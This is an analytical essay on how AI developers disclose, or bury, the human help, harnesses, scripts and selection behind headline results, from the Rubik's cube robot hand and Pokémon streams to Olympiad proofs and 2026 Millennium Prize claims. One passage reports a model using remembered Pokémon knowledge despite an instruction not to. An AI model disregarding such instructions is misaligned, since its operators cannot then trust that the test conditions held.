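OpenAI announced the result on October 15, 2019. Its tweet, which appears in Boykis's *I spent $1 billion and all I got was a Rubik's cube* (2019), said the company had trained a system "to solve the Rubik's Cube" using a humanlike robot hand. The narrator of its video said, "We don't tell it how the hand needs to move the cube". According to Irpan, the video never mentioned that a separate program chose the moves.

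Four days later Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had criticized the AlphaGo Zero paper, posted seven objections comparing what OpenAI had said with what it had done. Wiltz (2019), in *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, summarized the main ones: a ready-made algorithm had worked out the solution, the success rate was low, the hand had not been shown to handle other objects, and the developers had modified both the hand and the cube. Marcus called the work itself impressive.

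The objection about the sensors was the strongest. Irpan, who didn't mind the solver, was disappointed to learn about the sensors only from the paper. Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's head of robotics, replied to Marcus that the company had weaker results without them. When Marcus said the success rate on a full scramble without sensors was zero, Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." The paper's table supports Marcus, at least for the ten trials it reports.

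The objection about other objects concerned OpenAI's forecast that such training "lays the foundation for general-purpose robots", which one puzzle could not establish. OpenAI later paused its robotics research. The Robot Report attributed this to the company's view that the market was not ready, so the pause is not evidence that the method had failed.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Wired that the work was not "total hype", but that people would watch the video and wrongly expect the hand to shuffle cards next. The low success rate might have tempered such expectations, but it appears more than twenty pages into the paper and is not in the abstract. The blog post did better, giving the rates near the top, in a passage that Boykis quoted two weeks after the announcement. In a tweet reproduced by The Next Web, a technology news site, Zachary Lipton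 of Carnegie Mellon University called the research interesting but disliked seeing "weapons-grade press releases" become the main way of spreading it.

Some press coverage bore out these worries. MIT Technology Review's headline said that the hand had taught itself, and The Washington Post announced that it had "learned to solve a Rubik's Cube on its own". Science World, a magazine for schoolchildren, credited the strategies the AI had learned with solving the puzzle "in just 20 moves", although it was Kociemba's algorithm that found short solutions. Upfront, another school magazine, said the system could learn to solve the cube "largely on its own". Even Wiltz, in an article explaining the dispute, wrote that OpenAI had taught an AI "the rules and methods of solving a cube".

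In OpenAI's defense, both the post and the paper named the algorithm. Exxact thought the wording was unlikely to mislead interested readers and noted that another group had described similar work the same way. VentureBeat named the solver in its report, so a journalist who read the paper could get this right. The most popular comment in one Reddit discussion called Marcus's summary "much more misleading than the blog post". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the criticism was in bad faith, and Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, said the company was contacting news outlets to correct mistakes.

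Naming the solver did not ensure that ordinary readers understood the result, and the articles above suggest that many did not. OpenAI also had some influence on what journalists wrote. Liang and Kurenkov, in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, observed that it tended to share its work with reporters before most researchers had seen it, so that articles came out on the day of the announcement. Outside experts had little time to point out the solver or the sensors before the first headlines. Irpan seems right that OpenAI was acting in good faith but simplified so much that it lost important details.

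Marcus suggested the title "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning". That would have removed the ambiguity in "solving", which can mean either working out the moves or carrying them out, and would probably have prevented the Washington Post's mistake. JPT's *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, an excerpt from an essay by Marcus, quotes the newspaper's correction that OpenAI had worked on physical manipulation and "not on solving the puzzle". Marcus suspected that few readers of the original story saw the correction.

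Even with a better title, the post would have needed another sentence to disclose the sensors, such as "In ten trials with sensors inside the cube, the hand completed two full scrambles; with cameras alone, it completed none." OpenAI would have lost little by saying this because, as The Next Web argued, a hand that can turn an object without dropping it while people interfere is more impressive than a program that solves the puzzle.

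### When a person moves the robot

Nobody in the cube dispute doubted that the network was moving the fingers, but viewers of a humanoid robot often can't be sure that a network is controlling it. A person may be controlling it from a distance, which is called teleoperation. The operator typically wears a headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras and uses gloves or hand controllers that record the operator's movements, which software converts into commands for the robot's joints. Control can also be shared, with a learned policy keeping the robot balanced while a person guides its arms or speaks through its loudspeaker.

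Companies have good reasons to use teleoperation, since it shows what the hardware can do and produces recordings that a policy can learn from. But a viewer who does not know about the operator will credit the robot with the operator's eyesight and judgment, which are among the hardest things to automate.

In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a person's hand at the edge of the frame, moving in time with the robot's. Musk then added that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously, and predicted that one day it would do so without a fixed table and a box containing a single shirt. His follow-up was useful because it disclosed the arranged scene as well as the operator, but it would have been more useful in the original post, since people can share the video without the follow-up.

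That October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event near Los Angeles. Musk told the audience that the robots would walk among them, but did not explain that people would help control them. Some guests asked, and in one widely shared video a robot replied that a human was assisting it. A few days later, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that staff had remotely controlled some of the robots' actions, though the robots had used AI to walk. The walking may have been autonomous, but the conversation and bartending were not, and guests had no easy way to tell which was which.

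1X, a robotics company, was more open when it began taking orders for its household robot, NEO, in October 2025. It said that owners could schedule a company expert to guide the robot through chores it did not know. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch and reported that a person in a headset had controlled everything it did for her, including when it took about five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told Stern that NEO would do most chores by itself when it reached customers in 2026. A buyer who read only about the expert service might have thought human control was an occasional backup, although NEO relied on it throughout Stern's test.

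A short note can prevent most of this confusion. In March 2024 the robotics company Figure released a video in which its robot handed an apple to a man who had asked for something to eat. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that the robot was not teleoperated and that the company had filmed continuously at normal speed. A colleague explained that a model from OpenAI interpreted the request and selected which learned behavior to run. Neither of them gave a success rate.

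### Speed, cuts and repeated takes

Editing can make even an autonomous robot look more capable than it is. At four times normal speed, a two-minute chore takes 30 seconds on screen, and hesitant movements look fluent. A cut can hide someone putting back a dropped object or restarting the software. Repeated takes are harder to detect, because an unedited video of the tenth attempt looks the same as an unedited video of the first.

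OpenAI labeled its video of a full solve as unedited and in real time, but did not say how many attempts it had filmed. At the 20% success rate for the hardest scrambles, recording one success would take five attempts on average. Readers could at least work this out, since the rate was in the paragraph below the video.

### Questions to ask of a robot video

- Who or what chose the goal? It may have been a person giving instructions, a conventional program such as Kociemba's algorithm, or a learned model. If the robot performed several steps, ask what put them in order.
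- Who moved the robot? "AI-powered" is not an answer, because a robot can balance by itself while a person controls its hands. The company should say whether anyone was operating any part of it, including its voice, and whether anyone stepped in.
- How many attempts did the company make? The useful answer is a number of successes out of a number of trials, together with what counted as a failure. Ask too whether those trials used the same equipment as the video.
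- What was fixed in the scene? Look for objects that always start in the same place, markers or sensors on them, and cameras around the room. If the robot trained in that same room with those same objects, the video says little about how it would do in a stranger's kitchen.
- At what speed does the video play, and does it contain cuts? If there is no label, a clock, running water or a person walking in the background can reveal the speed.

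## Finding the harness and human help behind a language-model result

Much of the engineering behind OpenAI Five and the robot hand went into training, where the developers designed a reward and a simulated world for one task. A company that wants a language model to finish a game or prove a theorem can start with a model that already has general abilities. People then help with the particular task through the harness, the messages they send while the model works, and their choice of which output to publish. They can change any of these during the run they are reporting, so a good description has to include when they gave each kind of help.

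### Gemini plays Pokémon

In the Pokémon role-playing games, the player explores towns and caves, collects creatures, and fights a series of opponents, ending with a group called the Elite Four. In early 2025, Anthropic began live-streaming its language model Claude playing Pokémon Red. On March 28, Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, started a similar stream in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played the nearly identical Pokémon Blue. Gemini finished on May 2. No Claude model finished on Anthropic's stream until a year later.

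Zhang's page about the stream, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), describes what the harness supplied:

| Part of the harness | What it did |
|---|---|
| Game data | Read the player's position, the state of the team and details of the map from the game's memory, and passed them to Gemini as text |
| Grid | Drew a grid over each screenshot to help Gemini judge positions |
| Map | Kept a text map of the places Gemini had explored |
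| Summaries | Replaced old messages with a summary about every 100 actions |
| Pathfinder | A second copy of Gemini that planned routes |
| Boulder Puzzle Strategist | A copy that worked out how to push boulders in a late cave |
| Guidance Gemini | A copy that criticized the last 100 actions every 25 turns and suggested what to do next |

The helpers in the last three rows are all Gemini, but Zhang supplied part of the knowledge of how to play by deciding that the game called for a route planner and a boulder specialist. Bradshaw (2025), in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon*, noted that Zhang added the pathfinder on April 14 and that it enabled Gemini to solve a maze it had been unable to solve before.

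Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), suggests that Gemini's result depended on text from the game's memory and very little on the screenshots, though viewers who saw the game's picture could easily assume that Gemini was playing from it. Gemini had trouble reading the Game Boy's pixels, and when Zhang removed the images for part of the game, it played about as well as before. The report gives no figures for this ablation.

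Zhang kept improving the harness during the first run, which took 813 hours. On May 22, Gemini started again with a fixed harness and finished in 406.5 hours. The second run also used a newer version of Gemini, so we can't tell from the two times how much the harness saved. Google called the second run "fully autonomous", which is a fair description of the run itself. But Gemini still benefited from Zhang's earlier help, because he had spent the first run finding out where it got stuck in the same game.

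Zhang disclosed intervening in the first run, and wrote that the interventions were never specific hints, except for telling Gemini to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. Bradshaw described another exception, when Gemini was lost in the maze and Zhang told it to stay on that floor and solve it. Gemini left the floor anyway, so the advice probably didn't help. A dated log of interventions would have let readers check such cases without watching the stream.

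Zhang also asked people not to treat the stream as a benchmark. Some Google employees were keener to present it as a win, although Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product lead, did mention the harness when publicizing Gemini's progress. In April 2025, Gemini had got nearly twice as far through the game as Claude, using about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. But Claude had no text map of the area it had explored, though it did have a tool that walked it to any reachable spot on the screen. Bradshaw concluded that no one could tell from the runs which model was better, and estimated that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs, which might take a year.

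### What "minimal" means

Developers responded to criticism of these harnesses by simplifying them. For later games, Zhang's team removed most of the hand-written helpers and gave Gemini tools for writing its own. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then automated the work Zhang had done while watching the stream. The model playing the game periodically reviewed its recent play for signs of failure and rewrote its instructions, helpers, stored routines and notes.

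They compared this self-written harness with a minimal one on Pokémon Emerald. With the minimal harness, the strongest model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, typically reached 98% of the game's milestones for $215 in fees. With the self-written one, it reached all of them for $130. The weakest model, Flash-Lite, reached 20% with the minimal harness and only 3% to 13% with versions of the self-written one, so a harness can make a weak model perform worse. In a separate comparison, a harness built by experts still needed the fewest button presses.

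The "minimal" harness in these tests still included a text map of the visible area, which the researchers added because current models are poor at judging space from pictures. Other developers use "minimal" differently, so an announcement that describes a harness this way should list what it still included.

Claude's harness for playing Pokémon gained some components and lost others. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red that May. David Hershey, who runs the stream for Anthropic, had added tools for enlarging part of the screen and saving screenshots, and had let the model press more buttons in one step. He had earlier removed a second copy of Claude that criticized the first, as well as hints about what things on the screen looked like.

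The previous model, Opus 4.6, was stuck for months in the last cave, where it had to push boulders onto switches. It either couldn't see the switches or, as one viewer argued, saw them but dismissed them as decoration. Opus 4.7 could see them without using the new tool to enlarge the screen, so the tool probably did not decide the outcome. The evidence is incomplete because the people following the stream did not know how older models would have done with the new harness. They also warned against comparing step counts, since one step could now include more button presses.

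A month later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* announced that its new model had beaten another game in the series, Pokémon FireRed, "with a minimal, vision-only harness". The caption of the accompanying video said that the model had no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. The announcement thus described the input clearly, but it did not give the number of attempts or steps, or explain how the model kept notes over a game far too long for its working memory.

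An outside developer tried to reproduce the run and published the code and logs with *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026). Each turn, the developer's harness sent Fable 5 one screenshot and the model's own notes. Fable 5 won the first gym badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. This is good but limited support for Anthropic's claim. The developer's run stopped at 2,000 turns, so the developer's view that the model needed only a larger budget to finish is an extrapolation.

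The logs also show that Fable 5 used knowledge of Pokémon that the harness had not supplied. It was instructed not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, yet it knew which creature its rival was about to choose, and it wrote down the details of an errand 141 turns before the game assigned it. Language models learn from the many published guides to these games. Nobody supplied that knowledge for the task, so it is not an engineered component in the sense used here. But it matters to anyone who takes "vision alone" to mean that the model would do as well in a game it had never read about.

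### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students write proofs for six problems worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a language model had solved five of that year's problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal.

Alexander Wei and Noam Brown, two of the three people on OpenAI's core team, described the conditions in social media posts. The team gave more details in a Scientific American interview, *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), and a Sequoia Capital podcast, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Google's main account was a blog post by Luong and Lockhart (2025), *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Luong and Lockhart did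 not mention tools or internet access, but Willison (2025), in a blog entry with the same title, reported that Gemini had neither.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Tools and internet | None | None, according to Willison |
| Parallel attempts | Used; number and method withheld | Used; number not given |
| Hints | None mentioned | General tips on IMO problems |
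| Training material | Curated mathematical data, with methods described as general-purpose | Extra training on proofs and multi-step problems; a curated set of solutions |
| Graders | Three former medalists hired by OpenAI | IMO coordinators |
| Sixth problem | Model gave no answer | Not solved |

Google disclosed more of the help that people had prepared for this contest, but one phrase is ambiguous. Luong and Lockhart wrote that they gave Gemini "access to a curated corpus" of good solutions, which could mean that Gemini learned from the solutions beforehand or that it could consult them during the test. The test would have been easier if Gemini could consult the solutions than if it had only studied them beforehand. Brown said that OpenAI's model did not retrieve documents during its test.

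OpenAI put more weight on generality. Brown wrote that the model was not built for the IMO, and contrasted it with earlier game-playing systems that took years of work on one domain. But when the host of the Sequoia Capital podcast asked how the system used several agents, Brown confirmed that it ran computations in parallel and said the team probably could not go into much detail. An outsider therefore can't tell how many attempts each proof was chosen from, or who or what chose it. The team considered having ChatGPT tidy up the proofs, but published them exactly as the model wrote them, in an odd, clipped style. This helps readers, who don't have to wonder what tidying changed.

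The harness could make a large difference on these problems. In a separate test by the website MathArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four other commercial models produced no fully correct solutions. Other people soon got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve some of the same problems by adding steps and instructions. According to a discussion of *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one of their prompts included "Let's proceed by induction". This names a method of proof, and finding the right method is often a good part of solving the problem. Google described its tips as general, but as far as the participants in that discussion knew, neither company had published its prompts, so readers could not check that description.

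### Tao's argument

Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician who won an IMO gold medal as a child, responded with a thought experiment. Suppose a national team's leader gives the students several days for each problem, or lets them use textbooks and computers. The leader might also rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, let the six students work together, or steer them away from unpromising ideas. The leader might submit only the best of the six students' solutions, or withdraw the team without telling anyone if none is good enough. The students still write every solution, but a team that would struggle to win bronze under the normal rules might now reliably win gold.

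The selection effect can be strong. If each of the six students has an independent 40% chance of solving a problem, and the leader can always recognize a correct solution, the team solves it 1 − 0.6⁶ of the time, or about 95%. The team would solve five such problems in a row about 79% of the time, compared with about 1% for a single student.

Tao concluded that comparisons between models, or between models and students, mean little unless someone other than the competitors sets the conditions. He also declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been disclosed before the competition. Disclosing the method beforehand matters because a laboratory could otherwise report only the method that worked, or stay silent if it did badly. Publishing a full description later does not solve either problem, since readers still do not see the discarded methods or learn which laboratories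 stayed silent.

Google's history shows that Tao's changes were realistic. In 2024, as Luong and Lockhart acknowledged, experts had to translate the problems into formal languages for DeepMind's earlier systems, which then took two to three days to earn 28 points, a silver-medal score. Google disclosed both the translation and the extra time. Gemini needed neither in 2025, so that result was a bigger advance than the seven extra points suggest.

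Tao's argument is weaker on the simpler question of whether the models could do very hard mathematics at all, because most students would score close to zero even with extra days and five teammates. Running many attempts in parallel is also a normal way to use a computer, and customers can pay for it, though they would still need to know how many attempts a solution took to estimate the bill.

Nobody outside the companies could check most of the conditions. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed Gemini's score and praised the clarity of its proofs. But the mathematician Emily Riehl reported in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that he also said the organization "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing, any human involvement, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. Google's post has a similar note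 at the end, far below its headline that Gemini "officially" reached the gold-medal standard.

In *IMO 2025* (2025), a member of the grading staff called claims that AI solutions were "officially graded" misrepresentations at best, because consulting a few individual coordinators was very different from grading through channels that all the officials had endorsed. Google could reply that the IMO's president had confirmed its score, and the proofs were correct either way. But "officially" was still a poor choice of word, because it could lead readers to think that the IMO had supervised the test, when it had only checked the answers.

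### The Erdős problems

In October 2025, OpenAI staff credited a model with work that people had already done. Kevin Weil, a vice president at the company, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs these problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

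Finding these papers was useful because the catalog's maintainer had missed them. An accurate post would have said that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems listed as open. Human mathematicians had already supplied the proofs. Checking for existing proofs takes a literature search, which Google researchers later included in their study of the Aletheia agent's work on Erdős problems.

### First Proof

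In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten problems from their own research as a test for AI called First Proof, and released their solutions about a week later. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the rules barred human mathematical input. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organizers, asked how anyone could separate the AI's contribution to a proof from the human contribution once people had helped.

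When the organizers ran their own tests of language models on the problems, they got two correct proofs, for problems 9 and 10. A proof nearly identical to the one for problem 9 turned out to exist already. Outsiders sent in many more attempts. Some seemed to come from week-long conversations between a person and a model, which the rules did not allow.

OpenAI posted its attempts on February 14. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of the ten had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, in OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company reduced the number to at least five, because it now believed that its proof for problem 2 was wrong. It also described the help its staff had given:

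- They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.
- For some attempts, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented on it.
- They passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style.
- For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

OpenAI was unusually frank in this account and admitted that the process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation. The first item is the hardest to reconcile with the rules, because deciding which approach deserves another try is a mathematical judgment that research students rely on their supervisors to make. Asking for a clearer explanation of a finished proof is much less serious, unless the experts had pointed out a gap and the model filled it in response.

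The disclosure's main weakness is that it doesn't link the help to particular proofs. Because OpenAI wrote "sometimes", "for some attempts" and "for some problems", a reader can't tell whether the proof for problem 6, for example, involved all four kinds of help or none. OpenAI added an appendix of prompts, but described them as examples that "aim to simulate" its staff's exchanges with the models. The actual exchanges would have been more useful. A ten-row table showing the help used on each problem would have been short and far more informative.

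The model also changed during the week. James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, explained that it was still in training and solved two problems at first, then others as it improved, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. The total therefore combines results from several versions of the model. A single version, run once on all ten problems, might have solved fewer.

Google DeepMind claimed more autonomy, reporting that Aletheia, its agent for mathematical research, had solved six of the problems with no human intervention. Critics objected that Google had two runs to choose between. Both can be true, because a person can leave an agent alone while it works and then choose among its outputs. A newsletter post was titled *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*, although OpenAI had claimed only "limited human supervision".

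Choosing between two runs raises a score less than choosing among the hundreds a company could afford, but the effect is not negligible. An agent with an even chance on each of ten problems would solve five on average in one run. If someone could always pick the correct proof from two independent runs, the average would rise to 7.5. The remedy is to report each run's score and say who or what chose between the proofs. After the first round, the organizers planned a second with tighter controls.

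### Agents and credit in autumn 2026

By the autumn, the problems were far more famous and computers were checking many of the proofs. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step follows from the ones before, but it cannot show where the idea came from, how many attempts failed, or what a mathematician typed along the way. So questions about human help remained open after the mathematics was settled.

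OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, on September 8, 2026. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Those figures show the scale of the search but not who chose the line of attack.

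The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. These denials do not fully answer the accusation, because a person can hear which method looks promising without seeing a manuscript and then put it in an agent's instructions. If that happened, the agents still did a great deal of mathematics, but any claim that they found the approach themselves would be false. The public evidence does not settle the matter. The best evidence would be the agents' original instructions, with dates.

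*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) dates OpenAI's release of hundreds of AI-generated results to October 6. The public total doesn't show how much human guidance was involved, and mathematicians may have steered some of the proofs closely and others not at all. Readers would also need to know how many problems the company tried. Three hundred solutions from 400 problems would be evidence of a reliable system, while 300 from 100,000 would suggest that it succeeds only occasionally. A general statement about supervision is even less informative for hundreds of results than it was for the ten First Proof problems, so labeling each result with the human help it received would be worth the effort.

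Later that month, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relies on, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*.

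The committee's finding concerns human help that came from earlier papers rather than from hints typed during the run. Mathematicians build on earlier papers, and an AI system may do the same, but authors cite the papers they use, partly so that readers can see which steps are new. A company that omits those citations makes its system look more original than it was. The committee could detect the uncited ideas in the proof itself because experts recognize the ideas of their field. It could not have detected private advice to the agents this way, so its finding leaves open how much guidance OpenAI's staff gave.

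The announcement that the Riemann hypothesis had been proved was more direct about the person involved. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

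According to this account, an expert helped to choose the direction, the help mattered for much of the work, and the model was ahead by the end. The account does not identify which ideas were Alpöge's or how many approaches the two tried and dropped. It also cannot show whether Claude would have found the proof with a less able partner, or alone. A headline that Claude had proved the hypothesis on its own would therefore go beyond the evidence. Mowshowitz's title names both of them. The headline in the newsletter Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), leaves Claude out and gives readers too little idea of what the model did.

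## How often headline results relied on engineered parts, and where they said so

Individual cases show that announcements sometimes leave out engineered parts, but they don't show how often this happens. In fourteen prominent announcements from 2013 to 2026, the developers disclosed the most important engineered part in the title or summary once, in the body seven times, and only in another document or recording six times.

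### Choosing and coding the cases

The table includes only announcements that credited an AI system with a specific feat in a game, robotics or mathematics. The feat must have attracted wide attention, and the people responsible must have described at least one engineered part themselves, which makes it possible to trace where they disclosed it.

The second column lists the main kinds of component, where "script" means any conventional program that did part of the work. The third column names the component whose removal would most weaken the headline claim. The last column gives the most prominent place where the developers disclosed that component. If a paper was itself the announcement, its abstract counts as the summary and the rest as the body.

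| Result | Main kinds of component | Most important part | Most prominent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN plays Atari games, 2013 | Reward, observations, actions | Clipped rewards and frame skipping | Body (a paper) |
| OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot, 2017 | Reward, actions, advice | Item lists picked by people | Post five days later |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Script, observations | Tree search | Body (a paper) |
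| DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents, 2018–19 | Reward, actions | Points for 13 game events | Body (a figure caption) |
| OpenAI Five beats OG, 2019 | Script, reward, observations | Scripted purchases | Post ten months earlier |
| Rubik's cube hand, 2019 | Script, observations | Kociemba's algorithm | Body |
| DreamerV3 finds a diamond in Minecraft, 2023 | Reward, actions | Rewards for 12 milestones | Paper |
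| AlphaGeometry, 2024 | Script, observations | Symbolic deduction engine | Summary (a paper's abstract) |
| Tesla's Optimus folds a shirt, 2024 | Human operator, arranged scene | Human operator | Follow-up post |
| Gemini finishes Pokémon Blue, 2025 | Harness, advice | Game data, map and route planner | Body |
| OpenAI's model at the 2025 IMO | Selection | Parallel attempts | Podcast, in reply to a question |
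| Google's model at the 2025 IMO | Human data, harness, selection | Tips and curated solutions | Body |
| OpenAI's First Proof attempts, 2026 | Advice, selection | Suggestions to retry promising strategies | Post six days later |
| Claude Fable 5 finishes Pokémon FireRed, 2026 | Harness | Screenshot-only harness | Body |

All fourteen results relied on engineered parts, because the third condition guarantees it. For six of them, someone who read the whole announcement would not have learned about the most important engineered part. These six are both Dota 2 results, DreamerV3, Optimus, OpenAI's IMO result and First Proof.

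The developers disclosed the engineered parts in all six cases. OpenAI had described the purchasing scripts long before its system beat OG, and the DreamerV3 paper describes the milestone rewards. In the other four cases, the developers supplied the information afterward, three times within a week.

Two cases could reasonably be coded differently. The Capture the Flag announcement mentions game points only in a caption, and its main text suggests that the agents learned without them, so a stricter coder would call it quiet. A more lenient coder would not count the OG announcement as quiet, because of the earlier post. So the number of quiet cases is between five and seven.

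Eight of the results have a paper or technical report, and all eight documents describe the engineered part listed in the third column. Of these eight, only AlphaGeometry had an announcement that mentioned the part in its title or summary. For the other six results, the main public account is a blog post, a social media post or an interview. Four of these six are among the quiet cases, compared with two of the eight that have a paper or report.

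The numbers are too small to show that writing a paper makes an announcement more open. But four of the five newest results in the table have no paper. If that continues, readers will more often have to rely on the announcement alone.

Developers tended to disclose the less important parts in less prominent places. OpenAI, for example, disclosed its use of human purchasing records in a footnote to an appendix. If the table coded every part separately, the developers would therefore look less open.

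### Atari games from "raw pixels"

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the system now known as DQN. Its network took the screen as input and estimated the total reward that would follow each available action. The system usually chose the action with the highest estimate. It played seven Atari games and beat an expert human on three. It scored 168 to the human's 31 at Breakout, but 1,952 to the human's 18,900 at Q*bert.

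Mnih and colleagues describe the input as "raw pixels" in their abstract, but explain in the body that they first converted each frame to gray, shrank it and cropped it to a square of 84 by 84 pixels around the playing area. They then gave the network the last four frames together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, explains that this last step matters because a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

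Mnih and colleagues also changed the reward during training. They counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1, whatever its size, because scores vary so much between games that a single learning rate would otherwise have been hard to use. As a result, shooting a target worth 10 points would earn the system the same reward as shooting one worth 200. They acknowledged this drawback and reported their results using the games' real scores.

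Frame skipping was the other main aid. The system chose an action on every fourth frame and repeated it on the frames between, which let it play about four times as many games with the same computation. In Space Invaders this made the enemy lasers invisible, because they blinked in time with the skipped frames, so the researchers used every third frame for that game. They disclosed this exception and said it was the only difference in settings between the games. But they concluded the paper by claiming their results came with "no adjustment of the architecture or hyperparameters", which contradicts their account of Space Invaders.

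The contradiction is small, and one setting for one game hardly weakens the result. But it shows how a summary can omit a qualification even when the same people wrote both passages.

Later work suggests that frame skipping mattered more than reward clipping. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) reports that, in multiplayer Atari games, skipping four frames clearly improved performance while clipping rewards made no significant difference. Those agents read the console's memory instead of the screen, so the finding may not carry over to DQN. The best number of frames to skip also depends on the game, so a designer who picks the number is deciding how the game should be played. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that researchers had got better results in some Atari games by skipping up to 180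 frames.

### Capture the Flag and the single signal

In Capture the Flag, two teams try to carry each other's flag to their own base, and players can "tag" opponents to send them back to their starting points. DeepMind trained agents to play it in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. In the company's announcement, *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) wrote that the agents had to learn everything from "a single reinforcement signal per match", namely whether their team had won.

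Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) reported in their technical paper, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, that an agent rewarded only for the match outcome learned nothing. The successful agents received rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or being tagged.

The agents' reward can be written as

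r = w(ρ),

where ρ is the event that has just happened and w is a table that gives each event a value. People chose the 13 events and decided which were good and which were bad. Each agent began with values of random size, positive for events such as capturing the flag and negative for events such as being tagged.

DeepMind then tuned these values by training 30 agents together and comparing them in pairs. When one agent was clearly weaker, it copied the stronger one's network and values, and the training program occasionally raised or lowered a value by 20%. Over many matches, this favored the values that helped agents win. But a 20% change can't turn a penalty into a reward, so the agents never had to discover that capturing a flag was good.

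The announcement therefore goes too far in presenting flag capture as an example of a goal that the agents generated for themselves. The agents learned how much to value a capture, but only after people had decided it was worth something. The announcement mentions game points only in the diagram of the agent and its caption. A chart further down shows an agent labeled "Self-play" barely improving on random play, but a reader would need the paper to learn that this agent was rewarded only for winning.

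The paper's abstract was more open than the announcement, since it names "only pixels and game points" as the input. But elsewhere in the paper, Jaderberg and colleagues described the feedback as single bits of information about who won. The evolved values helped a great deal. Agents trained with Quake's standard points leveled off below strong human players, while the full system passed them.

The researchers were more careful about the comparison with humans. Their agents chose among 540 combinations of movements, with only two turning speeds, which made distant targets hard to hit. At close range they had an advantage because they tried to tag a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans. Jaderberg and colleagues raised this in the announcement and described a further test in which the agents saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players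 still won only 21% of the time in that test. Because they handled this obvious objection so well, it is more surprising that they didn't mention the 13 rewards.

### A diamond in Minecraft

To get a diamond in Minecraft, players have to gather materials, make a series of tools from a wooden pickaxe to an iron one, and then dig deep underground. DreamerV3 learned to do this by trial and error. It built a model that predicts the results of its actions and practiced on those predictions. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) called it the first algorithm to collect diamonds "from scratch without human data or curricula".

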